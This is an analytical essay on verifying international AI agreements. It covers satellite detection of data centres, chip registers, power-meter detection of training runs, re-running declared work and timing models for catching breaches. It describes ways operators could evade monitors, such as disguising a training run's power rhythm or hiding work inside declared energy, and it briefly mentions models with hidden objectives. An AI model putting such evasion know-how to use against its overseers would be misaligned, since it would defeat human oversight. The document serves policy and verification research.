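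Huawei's Horinger campus is a good test of what outsiders can learn from images. The build log in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* starts with land clearing on 8 October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, twenty months later. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so the analysts concluded that it was unlikely to house powerful AI chips. Vapour above a cooling tower in one image and coloured ghosting around the fans in another showed that equipment was running. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers, and three of them were operating by November 2026.

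The pictures did not show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a lag of four months between sale and use, and estimated that there were 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The upper end is almost four times the lower, a much wider range than is usual for estimates of power.

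Analysts outside government have far better tools than they did during the Krasnoyarsk dispute, when the Federation of American Scientists had to work without photographs. The Federation has since published *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Measuring a known site is much easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and existing databases, then looks for them in satellite images. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the project began with 13 American sites that had about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent (90 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 79 per cent). Most of the rest is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites opened since 2024 and misses many below 100 megawatts. Intelligence agencies have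 better satellites and more staff, but how much more they find is secret.

### Where satellites stop working

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a data centre could get before each detection method failed. They put the limit for satellites at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size would fit into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of the area of the Krasnoyarsk radar's receiving face. It would still look unusual from above because it needs large water-based cooling equipment, which is rare on small buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

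A one-megawatt facility usually uses an air-cooled chiller of the kind found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a single image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. Those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. All were known data centres whose owners had made no special effort to conceal them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, with active concealment, even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", though they expect the larger ones to be difficult to hide. All three versions of the example project fall inside that range.

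### Power supply and heat

Utility records could help identify a data centre, because its electricity demand stays high around the clock while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories have the same flat demand, however. American energy statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, so a steady 40-megawatt load would justify a closer look but would be only weak evidence of a data centre. The method also needs the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding its own project would be unlikely to allow.

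A project can avoid the public grid by generating its own power, though the generators may be visible too. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI identified natural gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, partly from satellite images. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, and conclude that large-scale covert generation may be possible.

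The heat is harder to avoid. A 40-megawatt site gives off about as much heat as the midday sun delivers to four hectares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using infrared images to look for hidden data centres, especially together with inspections of suspect sites. Inspections would be necessary because a warm building could also be a factory. Heat is more informative at a site that analysts already know. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data centre has started up, but drones need access to the airspace.

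Baker and colleagues warn that these methods would work poorly on data centres that have strong security and are hidden, whether underwater or in some other way. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras could reveal an underwater site, and notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model.

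### Purchases of chips

Very few companies can make AI accelerators. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, under an agreement, each new chip could be tracked from the factory to a monitored data centre, and production could be halted if necessary. If that worked, hidden stocks could not grow, and the search for undeclared chips would only have to succeed once, when the agreement began.

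That first search would be difficult. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. The example project needs 29,000 H100s, so a million chips of that class would supply more than thirty such projects. There is no reason to think that anyone has gathered them in one place, but sales records alone could not rule that out.

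Ownership records also do not show who is using the chips. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Chinese companies have relied on smuggled Nvidia chips and on chips rented in data centres just outside China. A rented chip has a lawful owner and a known address, but the tenant's name is often secret. Estimates for whole countries are rough too. Published figures for China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

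Data centres need many other specialised parts, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking suppliers' documents for signs of undeclared sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combines supplier audits with satellite images, power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers in its proposed agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. It argues that these methods together make large projects hard to hide. This is plausible because the methods fail for different reasons. For example, a project with its own power plant may still have bought chips that somebody can trace. But making a project smaller weakens most of these methods at once.

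### Specialists

A secret project also needs people who know how to train large models, and some of them may talk, as Vladimir Pasechnik did about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and official interviews, as highly feasible and usable within a year.

Governments could also monitor where specialists work, and investigate if a group of them left their known employers for no clear reason. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, only two include monitoring researchers' employment, while six include satellite surveillance and five include protection for whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten did not estimate how often such methods would succeed.

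A smaller project employs fewer people, so it reveals less here too. AI may further reduce the number of specialists a covert project needs, and whose movements might expose it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that AI was beginning to take on more of the research into training methods, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

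### How the signature shrinks

Many of the best models already need fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that the example assumed for a project worth hiding. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ instead since June.

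The statement covers most, but not all, of the models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer backslashN called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models had probably used more compute. He suggested that if an early version of its top model, Fable, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and newer methods are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take around 10²⁶ operations. For now, the most dangerous capabilities would then require a training run near the size of the example.

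Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban development above a training compute threshold, and the thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows what each threshold would mean for a 100-day run on H100-class chips.

| Operations | Chips | Power for the computers | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | A site larger than Horinger |
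| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | An ordinary data centre with large cooling plant |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | A building with chillers like a hospital's |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | A few containers with air conditioning |

A government that wanted a limit its satellites could check would choose one of the top two rows, but according to Anthropic's figures, some of the most capable models now fall below both limits. A slower run also needs less power. A run of 10²⁶ operations spread over a year would need about 11 megawatts, though observers would have longer to notice it.

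The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a project needs power *P*₀ today and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it needs

*P* = *P*₀ / *g*ᵗ.

With *P*₀ at 40 megawatts and *g* at 6, the power requirement drops below 10 megawatts in about nine months and reaches roughly one megawatt after two years. Chips' performance per watt also improves about 1.6-fold a year, according to Scher and Thiergart, which raises *g* to 9.6 and shortens the nine months to seven. A project that depended on chips hidden before an agreement began would not benefit from these chip improvements.

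The sixfold rate could be too high or too low. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A small project would gain less from such techniques than the formula implies. But Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR as showing that progress there is already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. An estimate based on earlier years may therefore be too low.

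The factor Davidson identifies slows the decline but does not stop it. Within a few years, any fixed limit that can be policed by satellite today will allow much more capable models than intended. If the limit is lowered to keep up, it will soon cover buildings that satellites cannot pick out.

### What needs no construction

A trained model is a file of numbers, known as weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable disk. Anyone who copies the file avoids the cost of training the model. Running one copy takes about 16 H100-class chips, which together draw some 22 kilowatts. Running thousands of copies, as a large research effort might, would again require many chips and a lot of power.

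Adapting an existing model can also take far less compute than training a new one. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would limit new training to 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models to 10²³, which about 29 H100s could perform in 100 days. Companies can also train a new model on the answers of a better one. Parekh lists the outputs of American models as a third source of Chinese progress, alongside smuggled and rented chips.

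A better training method leaves even less to find, since a researcher can carry it in a notebook or remember it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research itself, including a group aimed at covert projects. Publishing new methods would also be risky. According to backslashN, a proposed agreement called Plan A would share them openly, assuming that monitors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption fails if the methods work on much smaller clusters.

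Discovering a method does leave some trace, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress depends on research labour *L* and research compute *C*:

speed ∝ *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵.

On this model, a hidden group with as much research labour as a leading company but a tenth of its research compute would still advance at about 35 per cent of the company's speed. With a hundredth of the compute, it would advance at about 13 per cent of that speed.

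## How could inspectors tell what a data centre is being used for?

The direction and tilt of the Krasnoyarsk radar's antennas helped analysts work out what it was for, but nothing on the outside of a data centre shows which jobs its chips are doing. The same chips can train a model and run it to answer users' questions, which engineers call inference, and the operator can switch between the two in seconds. In 1988 the Soviets tried to prove that their radar lacked the computers and data links for early warning. The Americans would not rely on features that a satellite could not check, and in a data centre those include almost everything that matters.

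### The dead zone

Governments have managed to limit some weapons that share their technology with civilian products, but not others. To find out why, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies on two properties in *Dual Use Deception*. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Heavy guns and armour, for example, distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

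| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: satellites could check the limits | Warships: governments relied on their own intelligence |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: governments let inspectors in | Anti-satellite weapons: talks failed |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check how it is being used. Governments accept these visits because they reveal little about the rest of their armed forces. Satellites are harder to inspect without exposing secrets. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that checking compliance with a ban on anti-satellite weapons could reveal too much about American satellites used for other purposes.

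Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, which they call a "dead zone" for arms control. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, and governments to refuse access to algorithms they also use in many other weapons and products. This prediction is strongest for rules about AI inside weapons. A rule about very large training runs would apply to far fewer sites, all of them big. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore puts large AI clusters somewhere between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, which satellites cannot sort into legal and illegal.

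### What monitoring gives away

Inspectors who can see enough to catch a violation may also see things that would help their own country in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control, and set it out in a mathematical model. A state that has promised not to arm can pay a cost *k* to try in secret. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and everyone then knows about it. If it fails, the other side still detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving out a factor for discounting the future, the state keeps its promise if

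[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

*S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer a state for complying, and *G* is what the state would gain by arming successfully compared with being caught and punished. Better monitoring raises *τ*, which makes cheating less attractive. But opening up to inspectors can weaken the inspected state's military position. If one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

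Coe and Vaynman's evidence includes Iraq, which obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. They conclude that Iraq did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons programmes. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered battleships, which spies could count.

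According to Daley, monitors checking that a training run stayed under a limit might ask how many chips a data centre has, how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also show how fast a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading company trains its models. Even a series of reports stating only whether a site complied might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, and a future AI system might extract more from the stored data than anyone can today. A government that expects this will supply less data, which leaves the other side less certain and more inclined to demand access.

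Daley's remedy is "filterability", a system in which the inspected country can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

### Declared sites and chip registers

Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the inspectors' job into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A cheater will look for the weakest check, so improving the other three adds little.

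All four start from a declaration of who owns the chips, where they are and what they are used for. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have each country find the clusters of AI chips on its territory and consolidate them. Starting before the agreement took effect, other countries would use their intelligence services to judge whether anything was missing.

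With a register of individual chips, inspectors could check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips has gone missing and inspectors look for *n* of them, the chance that they notice nothing is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The covert project in the earlier example needs 29,000 H100s, about 0.14 per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. If a register listed every chip in the world and somebody had diverted that many, about 3,200 random checks would give inspectors a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. They would then have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a chip that had failed and been scrapped.

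A register of chips would reveal little beyond the size and location of data centres, and there is a precedent for sharing such information, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A register needs no new science, although identification numbers that are hard to fake would help. It would fail if some chips were never entered, and could fail if someone made convincing copies of the identification numbers. It also shows only where the chips are, not what they are being used for.

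### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors could count the chips, look for hidden rooms and install cameras that show whether anyone removes equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, already checks buildings against their plans during construction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes many people and cannot be continuous. The rating is more about getting inspectors inside than about learning what the chips are computing, which inspectors cannot see by looking at them. An operator could also stop a forbidden job before the inspectors arrived.

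Inspections at short notice would help. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, no country has yet used this power. The paper also suggests stationing auditors permanently inside leading AI organisations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at power plants since 1978. Resident auditors would learn far more than occasional visitors, including about matters unrelated to compliance.

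### The beat of a training run

Inspectors could use power meters to monitor a data centre continuously. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so the site's demand rises and falls regularly. Inference handles a constantly changing mix of requests, so its power demand has no such rhythm.

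Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a whole facility could detect the beat of a training run even as it drifted. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so testing each one separately would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. The researchers therefore also combined the readings over a day, which allowed a much stricter threshold.

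The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the beat. Only one defeated the method, by varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. Its strongest version escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale training, an operator hiding the beat also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

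These results come from a model, not a real data centre. The meter also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle could set it off, and it might miss training that lacks one.

### A sensor on every chip?

A sensor closer to the chip gets a clearer signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the chip idling and doing inference, fitted a statistical model to the recordings, and used it to flag anything that looked different. The model detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds.

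The method needs no examples of cheating. The usual alternative is to teach a program to recognise training, including disguised training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) did this with readings from the chips' built-in sensors, using 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else. Kimpson reports that classifiers based on built-in readings can reach 98 per cent accuracy, but that detection fell to 43 per cent for one disguise the classifiers had not been trained on.

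His own method has a different weakness. Inspectors have to make the first recordings on the operator's chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal and may later miss it. He also tested only a small model on a single chip, and the monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, Huawei's Horinger campus, with an estimated 113,000 AI chips, would produce almost 13,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by looking for alarms that occur on many chips at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips together.

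### How much work could a meter miss?

A meter is much worse at showing how much calculation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the energy that a machine uses:

energy = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + overhead.

*C*₁ is the number of declared operations and *C*₂ the number of hidden ones. Each declared operation needs energy *r*₁, and each hidden one needs *r*₂. Both energies depend on the chip's voltage, the values it is multiplying and the precision of the numbers. An operator can therefore run the declared work using little energy, report that it used more, and use the difference for hidden work.

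Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that in the worst case a power reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because capacity is calculated for the declared number format, and hidden work may use a faster one. This is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to hide work from the power meter concealed at least 41 per cent of capacity. The limit falls to about 6 per cent if inspectors can re-run the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions apply.

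Six per cent of a large data centre is a lot of computing capacity. If the same fraction held at Horinger, the equivalent of about 4,800 H100s could be doing undeclared work, enough for roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. At Colossus 2, which is 14 times as large, the same fraction would be equivalent to 67,000 H100s, more than twice what the example project needs. A cheater might therefore do better to hide a forbidden run inside a huge declared site than to build a secret site.

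Power readings also reveal how busy a site is and when. That is sensitive, but much less so than the model itself.

### Taps on the network

Inspectors could learn more about the work from network traffic. Chips training a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, and a device on the cables could copy a random sample to compare with the declared job. Baker and colleagues point out that the strongest version would require tapping the links between individual chips, and therefore redesigning equipment that manufacturers build into or right next to the chips. Encryption would defeat a tap unless the operator shared the keys, and sharing them could expose the model and its training data.

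A tap farther out would be easier to install. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, without relying on processors that both sides trust. If a busy site sent out few answers, its operator would have trouble claiming that it was a customer service. But inspectors would need another method to check that the traffic came from the declared work.

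### Re-running part of the work

One such method is to repeat some of the calculation. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version for AI agreements in 2023. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and keeps the code and data used between one copy and the next. It also gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that it cannot later replace a copy without being detected. The inspectors pick some intervals at random, load the starting copy for each on chips they trust, repeat the calculation, and compare the result with the next saved copy.

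The formula for missing chips works here too. If a developer has faked 5 per cent of the intervals, inspectors who check 90 at random have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. For a run divided into 10,000 intervals, they would repeat less than 1 per cent of the work.

This could show that the declared training took place as described, but not that the chips did nothing else, so Baker and colleagues would combine it with power sensors.

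Re-running a developer's calculations would expose its most valuable secrets, which are its weights, code and data. One proposed safeguard is a separate computing site where the inspecting side supplies and controls the chips and the inspected side controls everything that leaves the building, so that little more than a pass or fail gets out. Baker and colleagues list such sites among the things still to be built. Large AI calculations also rarely repeat exactly, so inspectors must accept a close match, which a forger may be able to produce without doing the original work.

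### Security features in the chips

Chips could also keep their own records. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then log every job and sign the log. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. In principle, inspectors could use it to learn only whether a training run obeyed the rules.

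Nvidia's recent AI chips already support confidential computing. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each kept their data private while running code they had all inspected. Harack thinks this approach could be used widely now for commercial models. He would not trust it to protect state secrets from the United States or China, because it was not designed to withstand a great power.

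Past failures of such features support his caution. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Software updates cannot fix every hardware flaw, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips designed in each other's countries.

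Some proposals go further and call for chips that block undeclared work. This would help against hidden data centres too, but it might give one country a way to switch off another's computers.

### People who know

A forbidden project also has staff who know what the data centre is doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for informants and their families, and large rewards. Its model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

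Baker and colleagues add that inspectors should meet staff regularly and in person, so that an employer can't easily silence those who want to talk. They would confine both interviews and reports to a narrow set of agreed questions to limit leaks of trade secrets.

The number of people involved matters a great deal. If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is

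1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With 20 people it would be 18 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is illustrative, and a government would pick loyal people and watch them, so the true chance could be much lower. Automation may shrink the staff further, although somebody still has to build and maintain the data centre. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, but a cheater could remove that behaviour.

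Interviews might expose people who lie badly. Polygraphs would add little, since scientists have not established that they work for screening. Governments can also recruit spies without the other side's consent, but an informant's word is unlikely to persuade a third country that doesn't trust the government presenting it.

### Which tools are ready?

| Source | Ready or nearly ready | Not ready |
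|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Chip features, network taps and power sensors |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026 | On-site inspection | Audits designed to catch active deception |
| Harack, 2026 | Confidential computing for commercial models | A system fit for state secrets, which needs a few years |

These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different opponents. Harack begins with companies that want to prove something to regulators or customers. Baker and colleagues consider a state determined to cheat, and expect that chip features and sensors could be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer study that Harack led, also covers the harder case. According to IAPS, a think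 tank whose staff contributed, the study made pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics.

The power experiments of late 2026 moved one of the unready tools from proposal to early testing, but they also showed how much it depends on another unready tool, re-running declared work.

### Compute, capabilities or conduct

The difficulty of inspection also depends on what the agreement forbids. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for rules about which models are safe, because nobody can yet write such rules precisely. Daley defends monitoring compute for now but does not expect it to remain a good measure, because a model can gain abilities without a new training run by using more compute on each answer.

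Limits on compute also do little to restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster that small. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore also restrict research, which would mean inspecting offices and code as well as data centres.

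A rule about capabilities would more directly address what governments fear, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists what models can do among the things governments would need to know. But *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives or that its dangerous abilities stay below some limit. Testers who fail to get a model to do something may not have found the right way to ask. The paper adds that methods for examining a model's internal workings are not mature enough to establish these things either.

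Vaynman and Volpe would regulate what states do with AI rather than what they possess. Inspectors would not need access to data centres, but other states could respond to a violation only after the harm was done. That may be tolerable for a limited cyberattack, but it would work poorly for a model whose developers might lose control of it.

An agreement could combine these approaches. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that, before widely releasing a powerful model, developers must test how useful it is for making weapons of mass destruction. The agreement would use compute to select data centres for inspection, and the tests to decide what their owners may do with the models. The tests would still be fallible, and inspectors would still have to check that the data centre was running the model they had tested.

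## Would a breach of an AI agreement be found early enough to act on?

Catching a violation helps only if there is still time to do something about it. Paul Nitze's test requires detection and response (*D* + *R*) to take less time together than the violation needs to give a real advantage (*S*). For the Krasnoyarsk radar, *S* was at least six and a half years, and it grew when construction stopped in 1987. An AI project could be over in months, which would leave far less time for detection and response.

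### A fast case and a slow case

The covert AI project from the earlier examples needs 10²⁶ operations. In the fast case, it installs 29,000 H100 chips in an existing building with a good power supply. Elon Musk's company xAI converted a former factory in Memphis in this way. Gardizy's *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals* describes a secret reconnaissance flight in which passengers photographed the site from a propeller plane. The fast case assumes four months for the conversion and 100 days for training, the same training time that Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* assumes for a national project.

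In the slow case, the project starts from bare ground and takes 20 months to open its building, as Huawei did with its first building at Horinger. It then trains a model for a year on about 8,000 H100s.

Both cases assume that the project has its chips before work on the site begins, that training succeeds the first time, and that the model is dangerous as soon as it is finished. A response might take one month if governments had agreed on it beforehand. Otherwise six months is more realistic, since the Reagan administration took that long after finding the radar to publicly call it "almost certainly" a violation.

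| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the site | 4 months | 20 months |
| Training | About 3 months | 12 months |
| Total (*S*) | 7 months | 32 months |
| Latest useful discovery, if the response takes 1 month | Month 6 | Month 31 |
| Latest useful discovery, if the response takes 6 months | Month 1 | Month 26 |

American analysts identified the Krasnoyarsk radar 24 to 30 months after work began. If they took as long to find the fast project, it would have finished its model at least 17 months earlier. They might just catch the slow project in time, but its computers draw only about 11 megawatts, which is close to the limit of what satellites can detect. In either case, there would be no time for a dispute like the one over the radar, which lasted six years.

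Real projects may be slower. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that securing power and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States. But companies most want to get rid of this delay. Using a financial model, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Unlike the builders of a Soviet radar, data-centre owners make money by finishing early, so they have a strong reason to shorten the stage that gives outsiders time to notice.

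A government could also misuse a declared data centre instead of building a new one. The same run would take 36 days at Horinger and two and a half days at Colossus 2. If inspectors needed a full day of power readings to be sure, they would have a day and a half left at Colossus 2, so the means of stopping the run would already have to be on site. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that once all chips are in monitored facilities, the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, and that shutdown remains reliable when other safeguards are in doubt. This works only if the inspectors control the switch. A government that wanted to finish a short run could lock them out for a few days, although it would struggle to give an innocent explanation.

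### How much could one hidden project achieve?

A single training run may not give anyone a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, AI developers working at full speed take 18 months to go from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field.

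A covert project would have far less compute. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, estimates for the same group that having a tenth of the compute would make progress about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. The 18 months would then become nine years, with a range of about five to twelve.

Ryan Greenblatt's formula gives a less than threefold slowdown if the hidden group has a tenth of the leader's compute but the same amount of research labour. But if AI systems do the research, a tenth of the compute also means roughly a tenth of the labour, and the slowdown is tenfold. Larsen's estimate lies between these two figures.

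Nine years would be as long as the lead time on the radar. But that figure holds only if the project starts at the same point as everyone else and makes its own discoveries. A project that stole a nearly finished model or had hidden more chips would need far less time.

### Why a pause becomes harder to police

A pause in AI development makes the timing worse as it goes on, because companies keep installing new computers. Gan models two countries that both stop developing stronger AI when one of them is six months ahead. If the follower secretly carries on at a constant research speed, it catches up with the stationary leader after

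*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. Here *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is what the follower's own research adds each month, and *δ* is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. Copying yields less as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lead. *T* takes the place of *S* in Nitze's test.

Gan then assumes that compute doubles every six months. A violation that begins a year into the pause closes the gap in 8.6 months, and one that begins after two years closes it in 5.7 months. Detection after ten months would be early enough for a violation that begins at the start of the pause, but too late for one that begins a year in.

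Governments also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. If it would produce a finding *m* times a month on average, the chance of catching a violation in time is

1 − e⁻ᵐᵀ.

A shorter *T* therefore requires a higher *m*, which costs more. With the values Gan assigns to survival, strategic control and the cost of monitoring, both governments could be willing to comply until month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter a violation costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates are only illustrative, because Gan had no evidence for the values of survival and control.

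In this model, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter a violation at the start of the pause, but 68 per cent of any attempts would still succeed. About half would succeed even with the most monitoring that both governments would pay for. That success rate may be tolerable if the violator gains only a limited advantage, but not if it might build a system that nobody can control.

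A follower that overtakes a paused leader may still lose, though. In Gan's baseline, the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the highest level first, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead.

### What would an agreement have to forbid?

A training run is more like the ABM Treaty's interceptors than its radars, because it is the last step and may take little time. An AI agreement would have to restrict an earlier step to leave time to act on a breach.

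Chip factories are the closest match to the radars because they are few and very large. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody today could secretly build one that made leading AI chips. They expect even the smaller factories of the future to be easier to find than the data centres those factories supply. In Gan's model, time runs out because compute keeps growing, so limiting chip production would also allow more time.

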